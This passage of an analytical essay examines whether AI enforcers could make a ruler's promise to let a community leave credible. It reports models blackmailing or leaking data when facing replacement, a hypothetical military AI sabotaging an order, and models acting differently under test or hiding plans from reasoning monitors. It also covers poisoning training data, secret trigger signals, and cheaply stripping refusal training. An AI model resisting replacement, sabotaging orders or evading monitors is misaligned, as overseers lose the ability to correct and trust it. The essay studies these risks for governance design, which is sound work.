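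It also has to settle who decides whether a departure qualifies. If the ruler decides, the guarantee is only as reliable as the ruler's word. If the enforcer decides, its reading may favour the ruler, since training on human approval tends to make language models agree with the people they work for. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would want neutral agents. A government's lawyers look for defensible readings that suit their employer, and governments would probably expect the same from their AI agents.

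They suggest a tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. It could decide hypothetical cases in advance, such as whether tools bought with the ruler's loans count as the community's property. The enforcer would have precedents by the day of departure, when the ruler has the most reason to claim that the promise is unclear. This only helps if the ruler can't choose the judges.

A clear rule can still fail if the ruler can fake the conditions it depends on. If the guarantee lapses when the community attacks, the ruler could send the enforcer false reports of an attack, or stage one. Patell and Guest discuss this problem for weapons designed to fire only in response to aggression, which both sides have an incentive to deceive. They think a limit on where a weapon can operate would be more robust, because the weapon only has to work out where it is. An exit guarantee could use the same idea.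 The rule "No enforcer may stop a vehicle on the north road during the month of departure" leaves the enforcer less to judge than a rule with an exception for threats.

The evidence an enforcer uses to interpret the text is another weak point. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that produced up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. A ruler could likewise publish years of invented cases in which everyone understood "property" to exclude livestock. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that AI agents rely only on authenticated records. Somebody other than the ruler should therefore keep those records.

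The ruler might also split the seizure into harmless-looking parts. One agent closes a road for repairs, another delays the export papers, and a third calls in a loan. Each may conclude that its own act is lawful, or that any breach is another agent's doing. A single agent can make the same mistake if it judges each act separately. If it accepts a 10 per cent risk of a breach, and the ruler orders ten acts that each carry that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach is about 65 per cent. The enforcer therefore needs to check both whether each order is permissible and whether the community will get out with its property.

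### Training the enforcer to refuse

Current models can make reasonable sense of legal texts. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that researchers anonymously entered AI-written pleadings in a leading international law competition in 2025, and that the pleadings received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect. The judges thought them clear and well organised but weaker in legal analysis. A model can also describe the right method of interpretation without using it. Two legal scholars questioned models about how they had identified a rule of customary law and found that the models had run a general search of the literature instead of looking at what states did and believed.

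Getting a model to act on what it has understood is harder. Developers begin with a model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, which describes how they intend an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into such documents, and developers could add an exit guarantee in the same way. The rule in Anthropic's constitution against helping to concentrate power illegitimately might not be enough, because a recognised government could present the seizure as an ordinary tax demand. Mentioning the guarantee explicitly would be safer.

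Writing a rule into the document doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem, and note that users have often got models to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often against direct commands. Some second-hand evidence is more encouraging. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) say in *The importance of AI character* that alignment researchers have told them that good character training helps models behave well in situations the training did not cover.

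A ruler that owns an AI enforcer can practise persuading it in a way that would be impossible with a human general. The ruler can try arguments on a private copy, erase the copy's memory after each failure, and use only the argument that works. If each attempt has an independent one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

So the enforcer should probably not break the guarantee just because an argument is good. It could admit that it has no answer and still refuse, or send the argument to the tribunal. Sometimes the argument will be right, and the enforcer will be refusing to correct a genuine mistake. This is one drawback of making it hard to manipulate.

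### Letting the community check

According to Patell and Guest, a rival could rely on American AI systems to refuse only after confirming that the systems it knows about are unwilling to harm it and that there are no capable systems it doesn't know about. They describe the technology for checking the first condition as relatively new. Checking the second might require inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

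A community has to check the same things with fewer resources. It can stage a departure and see what the enforcer does, although some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose honest enforcers always pass, and enforcers that the ruler has secretly prepared for a seizure pass with probability f. A promise-keeping ruler then always wins trust, while a fraudulent one wins it with probability f. By the translucency condition, promise-keeping leaves the ruler better off in the exit game only if the test catches more than half of the prepared enforcers, or more than 98 per cent if seizure would leave the ruler with 102.

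Realistic drills might protect the community from an enforcer that behaves well only when it is observed. If inspectors staged departures often, and the enforcer could not tell a drill from a real departure, it would have to behave well in both. The ruler could defeat this by teaching the enforcer a secret signal that a departure is real. Inspectors would then have to find the signal or control every channel through which it might arrive.

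Reading the enforcer's reasoning is a limited safeguard. When researchers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, the models learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider settling for predictability, as people do with human judges, whose minds they cannot read. The parties would test the agents until they agreed that the agents reached acceptable conclusions. This is sensible for routine decisions, which are numerous enough to compare, but weaker for an exit guarantee, where the most important decision may come only once.

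Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that even an inspector who could see everything inside an AI system might miss changes the system had already made to its surroundings. For instance, an enforcer could have set up an ordinary program to freeze the community's accounts next year. A full understanding of the enforcer itself is also a long way off. Leskelä notes that after years of trying, researchers still can't explain most of what happens in the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons.

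Leskelä's alternative is an arbitrator, a much more capable AI system that would verify the promises of all the others. If several parties of similar ability built it together, none could easily bias it in secret. But a community and its ruler differ in ability, so a community that helped build an arbitrator might not notice a bias the ruler had built in. It would do better to rely on someone else's judgement. In Leskelä's simplest example, A can't read C, but A trusts B and B trusts C, so B can vouch for each to the other. A foreign power that runs similar machines might act as B. If the community is 80 per cent sure that the foreign inspectors are honest, and honest inspectors are right 80 per cent of the time, it can count on a sound report 64 per cent of the time. That is still enough to justify investing if the community would otherwise have 2.

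Undisclosed systems may be the hardest to rule out. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide large data centres, because other states can watch electricity grids, track equipment and send spies. But those methods are meant to find systems big enough to matter between great powers. A ruler that wants to rob one unarmed community needs much less, perhaps a few hundred older machines or a loyal human guard. An honest AI enforcer protects the community only if the ruler has no other force that could rob it, or if the enforcer would stop that force.

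### When the ruler can retrain the enforcer

Even if the community has checked everything and found that the enforcer would refuse, the ruler can still change the enforcer before the day of departure. Patell and Guest report that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that usually makes models refuse requests.

The time inconsistency then returns at an earlier point. Let k be the cost of retraining. Once the community has invested, the ruler can leave the enforcer alone and get 4, or retrain it, seize the property and get 6 − k. A straightforward maximizer retrains if k is less than 2. The community foresees this and doesn't invest. A resolute ruler would leave the enforcer alone, but would have kept the guarantee without it.

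The ruler has less reason to retrain the enforcer if the community can find out in time. Suppose the old enforcer honours the guarantee until the retraining is finished, and that with probability a the community learns of the retraining before then and leaves at once with its property. In that case the ruler pays k for the retraining and gains nothing. The ruler therefore gains from attempting it only if k is less than (1 − a) times what seizure would add to its payoff. The table shows how much retraining must cost to deter the ruler.

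| Chance that the community learns in time | Seizure would add 2 | Seizure would add 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 98 |
| 50% | 1 | 49 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Warning people that the AI has been altered may therefore be more useful than trying to prevent the alteration. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking that the weights in use match those of an approved model, and having agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their judgements at random. The community would learn if the connection stopped. Such a warning works best for people who can leave quickly with what they own, and a week's notice would do little for farmers who need a year to sell their land.

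Retraining also takes time and usually requires help, so the guarantee gives the community some protection against an impulsive ruler. A ruler that is furious with the people who are leaving may calm down before its engineers finish. The delay does not protect the community from a ruler that has planned to break its promise.

A ruler whose AI enforcer refuses an order may switch to another. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a military AI with an admirable character that sabotages an operation it reasonably considers unjust. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon and turns to a competitor whose model follows orders. In their alternative version, the model also follows clear, publicly tested rules about when it will help, and it stays in use. An enforcer that refuses only what the ruler has promised not to do should likewise give the ruler little reason to replace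 it in ordinary years, but its refusal becomes the reason to replace it when the ruler wants to break the promise.

### When the ruler cannot

The ruler could retrain the enforcer unless somebody or something else controls access to it. One option is to keep the enforcer's computers abroad. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. For an exit guarantee, the host would also refuse to load an unapproved model. They point out that a country strong enough to break the promise might be strong enough to take the chips back, and that few governments would let foreigners hold the means to disable their army.

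Another of their speculative ideas is an automatic penalty, in which a device would lock or destroy important assets if it detected a violation, which could include unauthorised retraining. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The device would have to be very hard to fool, since a false alarm might leave a country undefended.

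In each of these arrangements, the AI has become an external enforcer, because the ruler can no longer command it on this matter. A ruler that chooses such an arrangement is what McClennen calls a sophisticated chooser. As with MacIntosh's irrevocable dispositions, we cannot judge from the ruler's good behaviour on the day of departure whether keeping the promise is rational.

Still, a ruler that could build its own restraint into the machine could make credible promises even if nobody else was strong enough to punish it for breaking them. Rulers have usually needed a parliament, a foreign bank or a rival army to bind them, and some have had none available. The machine would have to protect itself from retraining without help from outsiders.

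Such an enforcer would be alarming because it would control the ruler's weapons and resist changes to its own behaviour. The community would no longer have to trust the ruler, but it would depend on a machine that nobody could correct if its training had gone slightly wrong. The models that turned to blackmail when they faced replacement were also resisting change, and an observer might find it hard to tell such resistance from a refusal to break the guarantee.

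An AI that carries out a ruler's orders would also lack the protection of having many officers who can each refuse independently. Suppose a seizure needs twenty officials and fails if any of them refuses. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the seizure fails 64 per cent of the time. If twenty copies of one model do the work, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of failure stays near 5 per cent. Training can raise that figure, but one successful retraining would then lower it for every copy at once. To reassure the community, a ruler could require several models from different developers to all agree before any property changed hands.

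### Carrying the guarantee into later models

A ruler may replace an enforcer for reasons other than escaping a promise. Better models will appear, and a ruler that kept an obsolete one to honour an old promise might be unable to defend its territory. The guarantee therefore has to pass from model to model. If the ruler adopts a new model every six months and the community expects to leave in fourteen years, there will be 28 handovers. For the guarantee to have a 50 per cent chance of lasting until then, each handover needs about a 97.6 per cent chance of preserving it.

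AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which offers one way to preserve the guarantee from one generation to the next. Patell and Guest describe a chain in which each system helps to develop the next only if the next will include the same guarantee and will place the same condition on helping with its own successor. They expect this to be extremely difficult, since developers can't yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation. The results on agents that have no motive to alter their own decision rule don't help much, because here the ruler chooses the successor.

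An exit guarantee has a gap if it doesn't cover the enforcer's successors. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a general who is planning a coup tells an AI system to make a new regiment that is loyal to him alone and willing to break the law. The system follows the law itself but has no rule against creating systems that don't, so it does what he asks. An exit guarantee would have to forbid the enforcer from helping to build another enforcer that lacks the guarantee.

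Even that may be too narrow. Patell and Guest note that an AI system which refuses to attack anyone could still contribute to inventions that others use to attack. An enforcer that would never rob the community might design a simple drone that it believes is for pest control but that the ruler can use for robbery. If the guarantee forbids everything that could contribute to a seizure, the enforcer can hardly do any engineering. If it forbids only obvious cases, the ruler will look for less obvious ones. I don't see a wording that avoids both problems, although monitoring what the ruler builds would reduce the second.

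### A guarantee that nobody can correct

The better these measures work, the longer any mistake in the guarantee will last. Suppose the text lets each head of a household leave with "his family and goods", and the drafters didn't think about wives or grown children who want to stay. An enforcer that follows the text will send them away against their will. If nobody can alter the enforcer, it will do the same at every later departure.

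Developers have a more general reason to keep AI systems correctable. Patell and Guest observe that many people regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as necessary for preventing accidents, and that a guarantee lasting through every generation would deliberately suppress that ability. A ruler could also use the same methods to make bad rules permanent, such as an order that its enforcers keep the gate shut for ever instead of opening it. Leskelä notes that stronger commitments make both threats and agreements more effective. A community that lobbies for unalterable enforcers therefore has strong reason to care who writes their original rules.

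Requiring both sides to agree to any change would solve part of the problem. The ruler could not withdraw the guarantee alone, and the two sides could correct an error that hurt them both. But the heads of households might not agree to a change that protects their wives, and a powerful ruler might frighten the community's leaders into agreeing to anything. A tribunal could protect people whom neither side represents. Maas and Olasunkanmi like the flexibility this offers but recognise that a tribunal may drift from what the parties intended.

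Another possibility is to let the ruler change the guarantee after a long delay. Suppose the community needs one year to leave and any amendment takes effect two years after the ruler announces it. If the ruler announces that it will seize property, the community leaves under the old terms and the ruler gets 4, the same as if it had kept its word. The ruler can still correct the rule about families, although some people will suffer from the old rule for two more years.

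Much less would then have to stay fixed. The enforcer could accept new instructions on almost everything, so long as it enforced the delay and protected those who left before it ended. The ruler could still try to retrain the enforcer to ignore the delay, so the community would need the same checks and alarms. Two years is also too long to wait in an emergency, such as a famine that strikes just as the community is loading its grain. The original text would have to provide for emergencies, perhaps by letting the ruler buy the grain at a price that the tribunal sets.

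### When partial assurance is enough

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, including diplomacy, the appointment of officials with a record of restraint, stronger legislative control over the use of force, and changes to model specifications. They do not claim that any of these is sufficient alone. They are hopeful mainly because a rival may need only partial reassurance. It may already doubt that AI will ever give the United States such an advantage, or that the United States would want to use it, so a little more reassurance could be enough to prevent a war.

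A community whose ruler already has AI enforcers knows that the ruler has the power to seize its property, and is uncertain only about whether the ruler will use that power. But the community will invest even if its chance of keeping its property is fairly low. If the enforcer has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, and the ruler has an independent 30 per cent chance of keeping its word, the community keeps its property 51 per cent of the time. That is just enough to justify investing, though neither protection would be enough alone.

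The calculation depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently of the ruler's intentions and of each other. A ruler that intends to keep its word has no reason to tamper with the enforcer, while one that intends to seize property will try to. If the enforcer would refuse an order to seize property only when the ruler is honest, it adds no protection. Multiple safeguards are more useful if a dishonest ruler can't remove them all in the same way. A foreign inspector, a tribunal and some property held abroad would be better than three separate promises in the enforcer's specification, because retraining the enforcer could remove all three promises at once.

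Timing also matters, because the power-shift problem gets worse as the ruler depends less on other people. MacAskill and Davidson suggest negotiating in advance over how powerful AI systems should behave. In one of their scenarios, a country that lags behind another in AI feels safe because both countries' systems follow a constitution that the two countries negotiated and can verify. MacAskill and Davidson want such rules to be acceptable to a broad coalition of those who hold hard power. Most communities that might want to leave would not be in that coalition, so they would need allies in it.

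The ruler's own soldiers may be the best placed of these allies. The ruler needs them until the machines can do their work, so they could refuse to hand over their posts until outside inspectors have examined the machines and the alarms are working. Some soldiers may also want the guarantee for themselves, since they are about to lose their hold over the ruler and may one day wish to leave.
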